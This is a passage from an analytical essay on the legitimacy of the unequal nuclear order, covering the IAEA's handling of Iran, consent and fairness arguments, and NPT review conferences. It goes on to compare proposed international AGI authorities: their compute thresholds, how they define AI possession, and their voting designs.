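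This is not strictly unequal enforcement of safeguards. An attack on another country's reactor breaks no safeguards agreement, so the Board could not have found the United States or Israel non-compliant under Article XII.C. The relevant rule is the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and the United States can veto any Security Council attempt to enforce it. The Board could only have expressed an opinion, as it did over Iraq and Ukraine.

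The Director General has spoken out more. In June 2026, after a drone strike damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah power station in the United Arab Emirates, Grossi told the Board that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" and that the agency had no double standards (IAEA, 2026). Russia had complained the previous November that his reports did not clearly condemn the strikes on Iran, and it is indeed easier to condemn attacks in general than to name a major contributor that carried one out.

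### The draft that Iran withdrew

In September 2025 Iran, with Russia, China and a few other states, proposed a General Conference resolution to prohibit attacks and threats of attack on nuclear facilities under safeguards. The United States circulated an unofficial paper in reply. According to Ulyanov, the United States said in it that the IAEA Statute does not prohibit strikes on nuclear installations. He took this as a sign that Washington considered such strikes normal.

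The American reading of the Statute is literally correct, since the Statute contains no such article. But the Conference had already declared, in resolutions of 1985 and 1990, that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the Statute. Iran's draft was therefore less novel than the United States implied in its reply.

Iran withdrew the draft before the Conference could vote on it, saying it was acting out of goodwill and at the request of several members. Diplomats speaking anonymously told the Associated Press that the United States, which pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, had lobbied hard against the text. They said it had raised possible cuts to its funding if the Conference adopted the text or restricted Israel's rights. Anonymous accounts are not conclusive, but the threat would match what the United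 States did in the 1982 dispute over Israel's credentials. If the account is right, equal votes in the Conference gave Iran's supporters little protection against a member that could damage the agency's budget.

### Do safeguards duties survive an attack?

The Western governments answer that Iran's duties continue whatever has happened to its facilities. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections. But she said that the agency saw no current technical or nuclear-safety reason to stay away, and that Iran could not suspend its agreement "under any circumstances". The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) makes the same argument and calls the report to the Security Council a required procedural step.

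This is mostly persuasive as a legal argument. Iran's safeguards agreement is with the agency, which did not attack it, so wrongdoing by the United States or Israel does not release Iran from its obligations to the inspectors. The other members also still need to know where the uranium is. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Murphy reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of it remain at one site.

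Najafi argued in November 2025 that the attacks had made normal verification "legally impossible and materially impracticable". He said the damaged sites were probably contaminated and that Iran could not safely send its own technicians there while the attackers threatened to return. That is a reasonable excuse for delay at a bombed enrichment plant. It was also consistent with Iran's conduct at the time, since Najafi could point out that Iran had admitted inspectors to every facility the attackers had not hit.

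The excuse has become less convincing since. Iran gave inspectors no access in the months before the September vote, apart from a routine inspection of the Bushehr power station around the start of June 2026, and Farrey said it had supplied no information about its declared facilities or material. It had not even told the agency the exact location of its fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it could have done without anyone entering a contaminated tunnel.

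Iran does have a reason to keep that location secret, since someone might bomb it. The agency promises confidentiality, but states in the Movement have complained about leaks for years. Ulyanov suggested in 2025 that friends of the United States and Israel should get both countries to guarantee that they would not attack Iran's nuclear facilities again. The four governments' September statements include no such guarantee. According to Davenport and Rostampour, President Pezeshkian said that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The Western governments want the inspections first, because Iran is already obliged to allow them.

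## Legitimacy: whether an unequal order can be justified

When Western governments tell Iran to admit inspectors, they assume that the IAEA has a right to demand this, even from a state that thinks the demand is mistaken. Philosophers call such a right legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines it as a right to rule. An institution has this right if its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing those who break them, and if the people or states under the rules have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on liking each rule. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has a reason of this kind, even if they dislike some of the rules.

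Legitimacy is different from effectiveness. Inspectors could find every hidden enrichment plant even if the government that sent them had no right to do so. Legitimacy is also different from acceptance, which is a fact about what people believe. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 parties show only that governments accept the treaty or put up with it, though *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) remarks that the treaty's supporters are fond of citing the number of signatories.

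Buchanan and Keohane also separate legitimacy from justice. They argue that people disagree too much about justice for it to be the test of legitimacy, and that progress towards justice needs working institutions. If they are right, proving that the nuclear order is unfair is not enough to show that states may ignore it.

### Sovereign equality and legalised hegemony

Sovereign equality means that every state has the same legal standing, whatever its size or power. States can still agree to take on different duties, but the principle creates a presumption against rules that rank states.

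The legal scholar Gerry Simpson described how international law has often overridden that presumption. His *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) uses the term "legalised hegemony" for an order in which the law itself gives the great powers special rights and other states recognise those rights. He traced it to the Congress of Vienna in 1815. The UN Security Council veto is legalised hegemony because the Charter grants it to five named states, whereas the United States would have more influence than Malta under any rules, through ordinary power alone.

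The NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 fits Simpson's description well, but the Board's designated seats fit less well because the IAEA Statute names no states. The American lawyer Christopher Ford, in the Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots*, suggests that the treaty may be unique in world history in trying to create a general rule against the spread of one weapon while in effect legitimising some states' possession of it.

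Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states can tolerate this departure from equality as long as it has a principled basis. If the basis turns out to be the self-interest of a powerful few, she expects the order to lose its legitimacy. Defenders have proposed four principled bases: consent, mutual benefit, a fair bargain and the merits of the institution.

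### Consent

The simplest defence of the unequal order is that states agreed to it. Nobody forced them to join the NPT, its terms were public, and any party can leave on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan disliked the terms and stayed out. A state that joined and took the benefits is going back on its word if it then objects to inspection.

How free the choice was depends on the state. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye, who had run non-proliferation policy under President Carter, recalled that American officials told South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s that they could not develop nuclear weapons if they wanted the United States to go on protecting them. From 1992, a state that refused comprehensive safeguards also lost most of its access to nuclear trade. Buchanan and Keohane similarly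 argue that joining the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary for a weak state when staying out would hurt it so much, and that consent must be substantially voluntary before it can justify anything.

But pressure does not explain every signature. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and had worked seriously towards a bomb, ratified the treaty in 1970. The United States was also entitled to put conditions on its protection of South Korea, so South Korea faced a hard choice but not the kind of coercion that invalidates a promise.

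A more awkward objection is that many of the governments that consented were dictatorships. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government with no right to speak for its people has no legitimacy to pass on. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah. The Islamic Republic could have left after the 1979 revolution but chose to stay, which is better evidence of consent than the Shah's ratification, though the consent is still the government's rather than the people's.

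Consent also covers only what a state agreed to. Iran accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, but it did not agree in 1970 to stop enriching uranium, which the Security Council ordered it to do in 2006. Iran arguably accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN, but that agreement is only loosely connected to the 2006 order. Buchanan and Keohane see the same problem in any large bureaucracy, where officials make so many decisions of their own that the original authorisation explains very few of them. So consent supports the basic duty to admit inspectors quite well, but it supports later demands much less.

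### Mutual benefit

Nye defended the unequal order in a 1985 article, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*, and again in a 2005 Taipei Times column. If nobody had the bomb, he wrote, it would be best if nobody invented it. But it exists, and if all countries agreed to disarm, some might cheat, most likely secretive authoritarian ones. Each new nuclear state also puts others at risk through accidents, theft by terrorists and neighbours who decide to get the bomb too. Nye argued that a government might accept those risks for its own people but has no right to impose them on everyone else.

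Nye therefore thought that impartial people could accept unequal possession under four conditions:

- the weapons serve only self-defence
- their owners take special steps to make their use less likely
- the weapons help to preserve the independence of all states and do not serve imperial expansion
- arsenals shrink as political conditions permit

He judged in 2005 that the NPT came close to meeting them.

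Suppose a bomb would add *b* to a state's security, but *k* neighbours would respond by building their own, and each of their bombs would subtract *c*. The argument works when *kc* is greater than *b*, because the state is then better off if everyone abstains. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 2, two imitators are enough to leave the state less secure. This describes Argentina and Brazil quite well. Each had more to lose from the other's bomb than to gain from its own, and inspectors could assure each that the other was not building one.

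It describes Egypt badly, because Israel, the neighbour that worries Egypt most, was never part of the deal. Israel is widely thought to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, so Egypt's abstention did not spare it a nuclear-armed neighbour. Egypt's restraint may still have kept Libya or Syria from trying harder to get such weapons.

The arithmetic shows that the world is safer with five or nine nuclear-armed states than with thirty, but it also leaves out disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. A critic can accept the arithmetic and still ask why the five should keep their weapons, since the critic is comparing today's world with one in which the five are disarming under inspection. Nye answered that the treaty can't require prompt disarmament unless disarming would make the world more stable, and that the conditions for this did not yet exist. He may be right, but the five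 decide for themselves whether those conditions exist, and they have an obvious interest in concluding that they don't.

His four conditions look further from being met today than they did in 2005. Russia has spent more than four years trying to conquer parts of Ukraine while warning other countries about its nuclear weapons, which violates the first and third conditions. China is enlarging its arsenal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

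Ukraine is an especially hard case because it returned the Soviet warheads on its soil in exchange for assurances about its borders from states that included Russia. Nye (2022) answered that all countries would still gain more in the long term from a strong non-proliferation regime than from arsenals of their own. That remains plausible advice for most governments and gives Egypt or Indonesia a reason to stay in the treaty, but it does not morally entitle Russia to keep its weapons.

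### A fair bargain

Tannenwald argues that inequality is tolerable because it is temporary and because the privileged states share peaceful technology and work towards disarmament in return. The inequality may last a long time, she writes, but it must eventually end. She objects that a treaty meant to disarm the world has become a means of managing the status quo.

She adds grievances that go beyond inspection. Some states own nuclear weapons, others rely on an ally's, and the rest have only law and norms to protect them. Supplier states have also been trying to discourage new countries from enriching uranium, although the treaty does not forbid enrichment.

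American allies share that last grievance. In 2013 South Korea and the United States failed to agree on whether South Korea could enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Korean leaders thought it deeply unfair that Washington allowed Japan to do both.

Defenders of the five reply that Article VI requires only negotiations and never makes other states' promises depend on the result. They also argue that the five have disarmed a great deal, since the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

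The first reply is correct about the text but weak as a defence, because more than fifty years of negotiating in good faith should have produced some result. The second is better, but almost all the cuts were American and Russian, most of them followed the end of the Cold War, and both states are now spending heavily to modernise their remaining weapons. It is not unreasonable for non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude that the five nuclear-weapon states mean to keep their weapons.

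Even if the five nuclear-weapon states have broken their side of the treaty, that alone doesn't free everyone else from theirs. Non-nuclear-weapon states owe their restraint largely to one another. Egypt's promise not to build a bomb protects Jordan and Saudi Arabia far more than it protects France, and France's failure to disarm is no reason to deprive Jordan of that protection. The five do lose their standing to lecture others about the treaty, and perhaps their claim to ask for stricter inspections than the original terms require.

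### Institutional merit

Buchanan and Keohane propose judging an institution's legitimacy mainly by how it performs and whether outsiders can correct it. They argue that state consent alone is not enough, and they reject global democracy as the standard because no worldwide public exists that could exercise it. For most of their tests, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. The table applies the tests to the IAEA's record, which Buchanan and Keohane did not do.

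| Test | For the IAEA | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democratic states | No democracy has left the NPT | India and Israel never joined it |
| No persistent violation of basic human rights | Inspectors count material and coerce nobody | Its reports can lead to sanctions that hurt civilians |
| Benefits that no feasible alternative would provide | No other body checks nuclear material worldwide | A Board of 43 could probably do the same work more fairly |
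| Conduct that matches its own rules and aims | The 2005 finding against Iran rested on breaches Iran had largely admitted | Romania received a non-compliance finding and South Korea did not |
| Openness to outside scrutiny and revision | It publishes its resolutions and safeguards statements | Roll calls are confidential, and the Board doesn't explain its designations |

The agency does best on benefits, which carry a lot of weight here. Without it, most governments would know much less about their neighbours' nuclear programmes, and no alternative is ready. It does worse on consistency. Buchanan and Keohane illustrate failure on that test with research on the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s, which found that the Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The Board looks similarly inconsistent, since it condemned the attack on Iraq's reactor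 in 1981 but stayed silent over the bombing of Iran's inspected plants.

The IAEA partly meets Buchanan and Keohane's standard that an institution be open to revision. They want its members and critics to be able to challenge who answers to whom, not just whether officials follow the current rules. IAEA members have always been free to challenge the allocation of seats, but they have rarely changed it.

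This standard has an acknowledged gap. Merely forbidding human rights violations does not respond to the familiar complaint that rich countries unfairly dominate global institutions. The standard leaves that question to continuing debate because people disagree about what fairness requires. But unequal voice is exactly what IAEA members have been complaining about. The standard gives Iran or Nigeria a reason to reform the agency instead of defying it, but it does not show that the present distribution of seats is acceptable.

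It also applies to the agency, not to the treaty's division of states into two classes. The IAEA did not decide that France may have nuclear weapons and Egypt may not. Even if the agency passed every test in the table, that division would still need one of the other three defences.

### The charge of domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree whenever somebody else can interfere in their life at will, even if they never do. His best-known example is the slave of a kind master, who may live well, but only as long as the master pleases. To escape this domination, people need some control over the power that others hold over them, such as a way to challenge decisions and have them reversed.

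This is why many non-nuclear-weapon states don't think the treaty's benefits are enough to justify the unequal order. Even if the treaty makes Egypt safer and the Board usually judges fairly, Egypt can't make the Board explain its decisions or get a bad one overturned, and it can't stop the five nuclear-weapon states from keeping their weapons.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Pettit's idea to compare ways of governing AI and includes the IAEA's nuclear safeguards as an analogy. Rost, who heads an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, rates each arrangement on six dimensions as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

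| Dimension | Rost's rating of IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy (giving public reasons that those bound could accept) | Adequate |
| Accountability | Strong |
| Corrigibility (power to correct or stop what it oversees) | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained |
| Subsidiarity (decisions at the right level) | Strong |
| Institutional resilience | Adequate |

The IAEA can combine strong accountability with strained non-domination because the accountability runs in one direction. Rost's evidence for accountability is that inspectors gather information about states, the Board debates their reports and the Security Council can punish. These mechanisms make inspected states answer to the agency, but they don't make the Board answer to the states it judges. Buchanan and Keohane noticed the same thing at the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

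The accountability rating still seems too generous. Rost defines "strong" as requiring an independent forum and demonstrated enforcement. The Board is a committee of governments with interests in the cases before it, and Rost notes that Iran did not face consequences for decades. "Adequate", which allows for limits in scope and capacity, would fit better.

The non-domination rating is about right, though one of the reasons for it is poor. Rost counts it as a sign of domination that the Additional Protocol is voluntary, since the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections. That is a weakness in detecting weapons programmes. A state that can refuse an inspection is less dominated than one that cannot. (Its neighbours may be more exposed as a result, but to that state and not to the agency.)

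Iran's case would have been better evidence. It showed that a state the Board finds non-compliant has no practical way to appeal and no agreed definition of non-compliance to hold the Board to. Rost defines "strained" as having channels for challenge that exist formally but face significant barriers, which fairly describes the position of a state that may address the Board but cannot vote on its own case.

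Rost made all the ratings based on his own judgement, using a framework he also designed. He acknowledges this and asks for independent raters to repeat the exercise. Until they do, the ratings are useful for organising the argument but add little evidence of their own.

A good reply to the charge of domination is Buchanan and Keohane's observation that weak states usually have less to fear from powerful states acting inside an institution than from the same states acting outside it. Iran's recent history supports this, since the Board passed resolutions against it while Israel and the United States, acting outside the agency, bombed it. Without the treaty, Egypt would still face Israel's nuclear weapons and might also face those of several other states. Concern about domination is therefore a good reason to let states appeal the Board's decisions and to make the Board explain them, but not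 to abolish the agency.

### Does unfairness weaken the regime?

Whether states *should* accept the order is a separate question from whether a sense of injustice makes them cooperate less. Tannenwald thinks it does, and argues that non-nuclear-weapon states that support the treaty refuse stricter inspections because the burden seems unfair, not because they think the inspections would fail. Her conservative critics, who she says include Ford, answer that governments base decisions about nuclear weapons on security, and that complaints about fairness are mostly an excuse.

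Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* is the most systematic examination of this dispute. It sorts the arguments for and against a link between disarmament and support for non-proliferation under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology, then compares them without testing them against data. It concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation, but that many other factors also matter.

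Knopf's 2013 Belfer Center summary, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, argued that progress on disarmament would probably have a modest effect on nonproliferation, and that fairness was the strongest reason to expect any effect. Research in psychology shows that people react strongly to unfair treatment, so governments might withhold cooperation even when it would serve their own interests. Deep cuts in American and Russian arsenals had won little gratitude, Knopf explained, because non-nuclear-weapon states care less about the number of weapons than about signs, such as American ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, that the five nuclear-weapon states mean to give up their weapons eventually.

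Knopf's reasoning is weak where he infers that some link probably exists because the case against one does not hold everywhere. The exceptions could be small or rare. His example is India, whose leaders cited China's bomb as a reason for building their own. But India would have feared a rival's weapons even if the treaty had been perfectly fair.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu examined whether belonging to the NPT makes states less likely to seek nuclear weapons. States with no interest in these weapons are the most likely to join, so members would look restrained even if the treaty did nothing. Fuhrmann and Lupu adjusted for this statistically, partly by estimating how willing each state was to commit itself to treaties in general, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

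The study is good evidence that an unequal treaty can work, but it has few cases to compare because few states have ever sought nuclear weapons and almost every state now belongs to the treaty. It also did not measure how fair governments thought the treaty was, so it can't show whether a fairer one would work better.

Other causes of restraint are also well supported. Gartzke and Kroenig report research finding that a nuclear ally's promise of protection reduces a state's incentive to build its own weapons. Scheinman (2021) lists such guarantees alongside the treaty's rules, the norm against proliferation and cooperation among the major powers. There are nine nuclear-armed states today, whereas forecasters in the 1960s expected 20 to 25 before long.

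In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the regime mainly by cooperation between the great powers. They compare its history with a formal model, a simplified game in which each player chooses its best move given the others' moves. They argue that both superpowers lost influence when other states acquired nuclear weapons, so they colluded to prevent it, each restraining states on its own side, and that the treaty helped them do this. The bargain with the non-nuclear-weapon states matters much less in their account than in Tannenwald's.

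A model of this kind can show that collusion would have made sense for both superpowers, but it can't by itself establish that this is why they acted. The history gives that explanation some support. Nye recalled in 1987 that the Soviet Union had tipped off the United States ten years earlier about an apparent nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and that Washington then pressed South Africa not to test. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues more broadly that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

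If collusion among the great powers held the regime together, a quarrel among them should damage it more than resentment among other states. This is roughly what happened over Iran. The Board's report led to sanctions in 2006, when Russia and China gave their support, but led to nothing in 2026, when they did not.

The record of cooperation since 2005 also suggests that the effect of unfairness is real but limited. The number of states with an Additional Protocol in force rose from about seventy at the end of 2005 to 143 at the end of 2024, even though disarmament stalled and several review conferences failed. Support on the Board for action against Iran rose between June and September 2026, a few months after the latest review conference had collapsed. If resentment damaged cooperation as much as Tannenwald feared, both should have fallen.

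Egypt, Argentina and Brazil are among the states that still refuse the Additional Protocol, and their nuclear programmes matter much more than the average member's. Brazil's delegate told a treaty meeting in 2013 that parties should avoid any measure that increased the imbalance between states with and without nuclear weapons. Governments also have other motives for refusing, such as protecting industrial secrets. But unfairness seems to weaken the regime most by discouraging a few capable states, and the total of 143 protocols does not show this.

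### How states have judged the bargain

In 1995 the NPT's parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period, and a majority decision would bind them all. Nye had predicted in 1987 that support would be hard to maintain if the superpowers did nothing to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. By 1995 the superpowers had agreed on large cuts. On 11 May the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

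The parties extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely without a vote, which makes their consent look stronger than it was. More than a hundred states had already sponsored the extension, so its opponents knew they would lose a vote. Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon and Syria objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel stayed outside it. Arab states let the decision pass only with a resolution that called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The parties also adopted principles on disarmament.

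When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the chance to demand concessions each time it came up for renewal. Their only remaining leverage of this kind is the threat to leave. Hisham Badr, an Egyptian ambassador, later said that his region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". In 2010 the parties promised to hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The conference did not take place, and Egypt walked out of a treaty meeting in April 2013.

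The later review conferences have mostly ended badly.

| Year | Agreed document? | Main dispute, where there was no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes, with thirteen steps towards disarmament | |
| 2005 | No | Earlier disarmament promises, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes, with an action plan | |
| 2015 | No | The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone |
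| 2022 | No | Russia rejected wording about the Ukrainian power station it had occupied |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence on Iran |

As the last column shows, the final objections in 2015 and 2022 came from nuclear-weapon states, joined in 2015 by Canada, and the 2026 dispute was between the United States and a state it had bombed. These three latest failures therefore don't show that non-nuclear-weapon states are losing patience. One government can block a text that nearly all the others would accept, so a failure is weak evidence of how many states are dissatisfied.

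Government statements about the conference of 27 April to 22 May 2026 support the same conclusion, with the European Union and Russia each blaming the other side's great powers. In *11th Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026), a statement to the IAEA Board, the European Union regretted the outcome. It criticised Russia's seizure of the power station, China's nuclear build-up and Iran's non-compliance, but did not mention the attacks on Iran. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, Russia called those attacks a severe blow to the regime and accused the United States and Israel of using non-proliferation as a pretext.

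The European Union also wanted the document to include concrete steps on disarmament, such as a halt to producing material for weapons. It insisted that the treaty's authority remained unquestioned whatever happened at the conference. That claim is too strong, because Iran's parliament is considering withdrawing from the treaty.

States most clearly rejected the division into two classes in 2017, when 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans nuclear weapons for every state that joins, with no exception for those that tested before 1967. It entered into force in January 2021 and has more than seventy parties. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

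Those 122 governments plainly do not think the five are entitled to their weapons, but they have gone on accepting inspection themselves. None of them has used the ban treaty to leave the NPT, and the ban treaty requires parties without nuclear weapons to keep at least the IAEA safeguards they already have.

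## Proposed AGI authorities: who would be bound and who would vote

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states by past nuclear tests. An AGI authority could not use that criterion, so its founders would have to choose another, as well as a voting rule.

Five published designs are detailed enough to compare. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that would certify countries' AI regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an inspection agency combined with an agreement on chip exports. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a UN body with weighted votes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty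 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to halt the race to superintelligence. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) is a tentative plan for governments to build AGI together.

### What it means to possess AI

An AI-possessing state has the developers and computing power to produce the most advanced models, and an AI-lacking state does not. The United States and China clearly belong in the first group and Chad in the second, but many countries are hard to place.

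Part of the difficulty is that AI models improve gradually, with no equivalent of a nuclear test, which seismographs can detect from another continent. Forethought's draft treaty defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. If governments disagree about when a system meets this definition, an expert committee decides.

Private companies also do most of the work of developing advanced AI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The British government can regulate DeepMind's offices and staff in Britain, but it does not possess the company's models the way it possesses its nuclear warheads.

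Copying makes this distinction even less clear. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has made the weights of its models publicly downloadable. A country that downloads or steals a model gains that model's capabilities but not the ability to build the next one.

That matters because AI advances so quickly. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and he thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. A leading language model from 2020 is already obsolete, whereas a nuclear bomb from 1960 would still destroy a city. A state could therefore stop possessing advanced AI if it went a couple of years without improving its models.

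Some states also have power over AI though they have no leading models of their own. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. They resemble the uranium producers that won seats on the IAEA's first Board.

### Where to draw the line

Most of the proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model. This is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A limit on how many chips someone may hold without inspection therefore limits what they can secretly train.

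| Design | Line, in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 10²² | Training needs approval |
| Christoph's UN body | 8.6 × 10²² | Training counts as AGI development |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 10²⁴ | Training is illegal |
| Belfield's agency | about 10²⁶ | National regulators examine the model |
| Forethought's project | 10²⁷ | Training needs the project's permission |

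(Christoph gives his line as 1,000 petaflop-days, which the table converts.)

The compute threshold determines which states count as having AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That model would make China a possessor under a threshold of 10²⁴ but not under one of 10²⁶. GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵, would not have qualified the United States under the higher threshold either. Christoph's threshold has the opposite problem of being too low, since OpenAI used more than three times that much compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, and nobody thinks GPT-3 was AGI.

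Even a well-chosen compute threshold goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years, or about 10²⁴ after a little over four. The authority would have to keep lowering its threshold, and whoever set it would decide which developers, and so which states, had to ask permission. Under Forethought's plan, the project itself sets the threshold. Under the superintelligence treaty, the head of the technical staff can change it for thirty days in an emergency, after which the United States and China must both agree.

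A threshold based on capability would address what people worry about more directly than one based on training compute. But Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. An inspector who waited for test results could not stop a developer from making a dangerous model.

Counting chips is easier, because chips are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. But each chip still has to be assigned to a country. An American company may own chips in a Norwegian data centre and rent them to a customer in India. Those chips would count as Norway's by location and as the United States' by ownership. Chips also age quickly, so a country with a large stock of old ones may be unable to compete.

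A calendar date, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, would settle who qualifies, but it would also give countries a reason to race before the deadline, and the list of those who qualified would go out of date as the frontier moved. Scher and colleagues make limited use of a date. Models that exist when their treaty takes effect can stay in use, but nobody may add more than 10²³ operations of further training to them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the treaty's limit for new ones. Their owners, mostly American and Chinese companies, could keep using models that nobody else would be allowed to build, although many of the models have public weights, which reduces this advantage.

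### Who has the computing power

The research group Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025, with the remaining 10% spread across all other countries. Companies owned about 80% of the total. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and Chinese owners disclose little. They are also more than a year and a half old. Still, the American lead was so large that gaps in the data are unlikely to explain why the United States ranked ahead of China.

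Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Countries therefore fall into three groups: two have most of the computing power, about thirty have some, and some 160 have almost none. In nuclear technology, several states were near the top from early on, which made it easier to pick ten "most advanced" members for the IAEA Board.

### Inspecting regulators instead of companies

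Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as international bodies check how governments regulate aviation and shipping. National regulators would oversee the companies. This should reassure governments worried about losing their companies' secrets, since foreign inspectors would not need to enter the companies' laboratories.

States would enforce the standards through trade. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised chips. Certification could also require members to have laws imposing these restrictions, so a member that was lenient with an offender would risk losing its own access to the market.

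The scheme covers only civilian AI, not AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The exemption applies to every state, but it most benefits those that can train advanced models for their armies. Similar exemptions are common in national law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds them across its sample and notes that the rules for military AI are often unpublished. An exemption is easier to negotiate than military inspections, but it would leave other states unable to check the uses they may fear most.

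Trager and colleagues want frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society on the board, with procedures that respect the interests of both groups of states. That aim is sensible, but many voting rules could fit it, including one that gives frontier states a veto and one that allows them to be outvoted.

### Weighted votes in a UN body

Christoph proposes a new UN organisation that would ban unauthorised AGI development and license and inspect large computing facilities. States, companies and civil society groups would all sit in its General Assembly. States with advanced AI would have 100 votes each, plus more for their technological contributions. A middle tier of states would have 50 each, plus more for population, and the remaining states would have 25 each. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need a two-thirds majority.

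If the tiers contained two, thirty and 160 states, the lowest tier would have 4,000 of 5,900 votes (68%) before any extra votes, enough to carry a critical decision alone. Whether it could still do so afterwards would depend on how many extra votes the leading states get, and Christoph's chapter on structure gives no formula for that.

He also says that no member or coalition may exercise more than 40% of the votes. Taken literally, this would stop the Assembly from deciding anything, because any group large enough to pass a resolution would exceed the cap. He presumably means formal blocs, in which case the cap would mainly restrain the poorest states, the only group likely to exceed it on base votes. They could avoid it by voting alike without calling themselves a bloc.

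An Executive Council of leading AI states, company leaders and rotating members from other regions would run the organisation by qualified majority, without vetoes. The United States and China seem unlikely to give such a body the power to close their laboratories if neither could block its decisions.

### A treaty run by two states

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues comes closest to equal obligations. Every party, including the United States and China, would stop training models with more than 10²⁴ operations and open any group of more than 16 H100 chips (or their equivalent) to inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead.

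Its Executive Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. They would set policy and the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve surprise inspections. All of this would require consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. According to the commentary, the Council emulates the "NPT's Board of Governors". The NPT has no board, however, and the Council bears little resemblance to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which can outvote any of its members.

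Suppose a Brazilian university wanted to train a Portuguese language model with 10²³ operations, a tenth of the legal limit. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site, and either could refuse permission. A Chinese company would also need an American inspector's approval, but China, unlike Brazil, would have a vote on the rules. Brazil could join the Council's discussions only if the Council invited it.

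States that stayed out would lose access to the chips. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, the members could use measures beyond sanctions to disrupt the work. To partly compensate states outside the Council, only Council members would pay for the regular budget.

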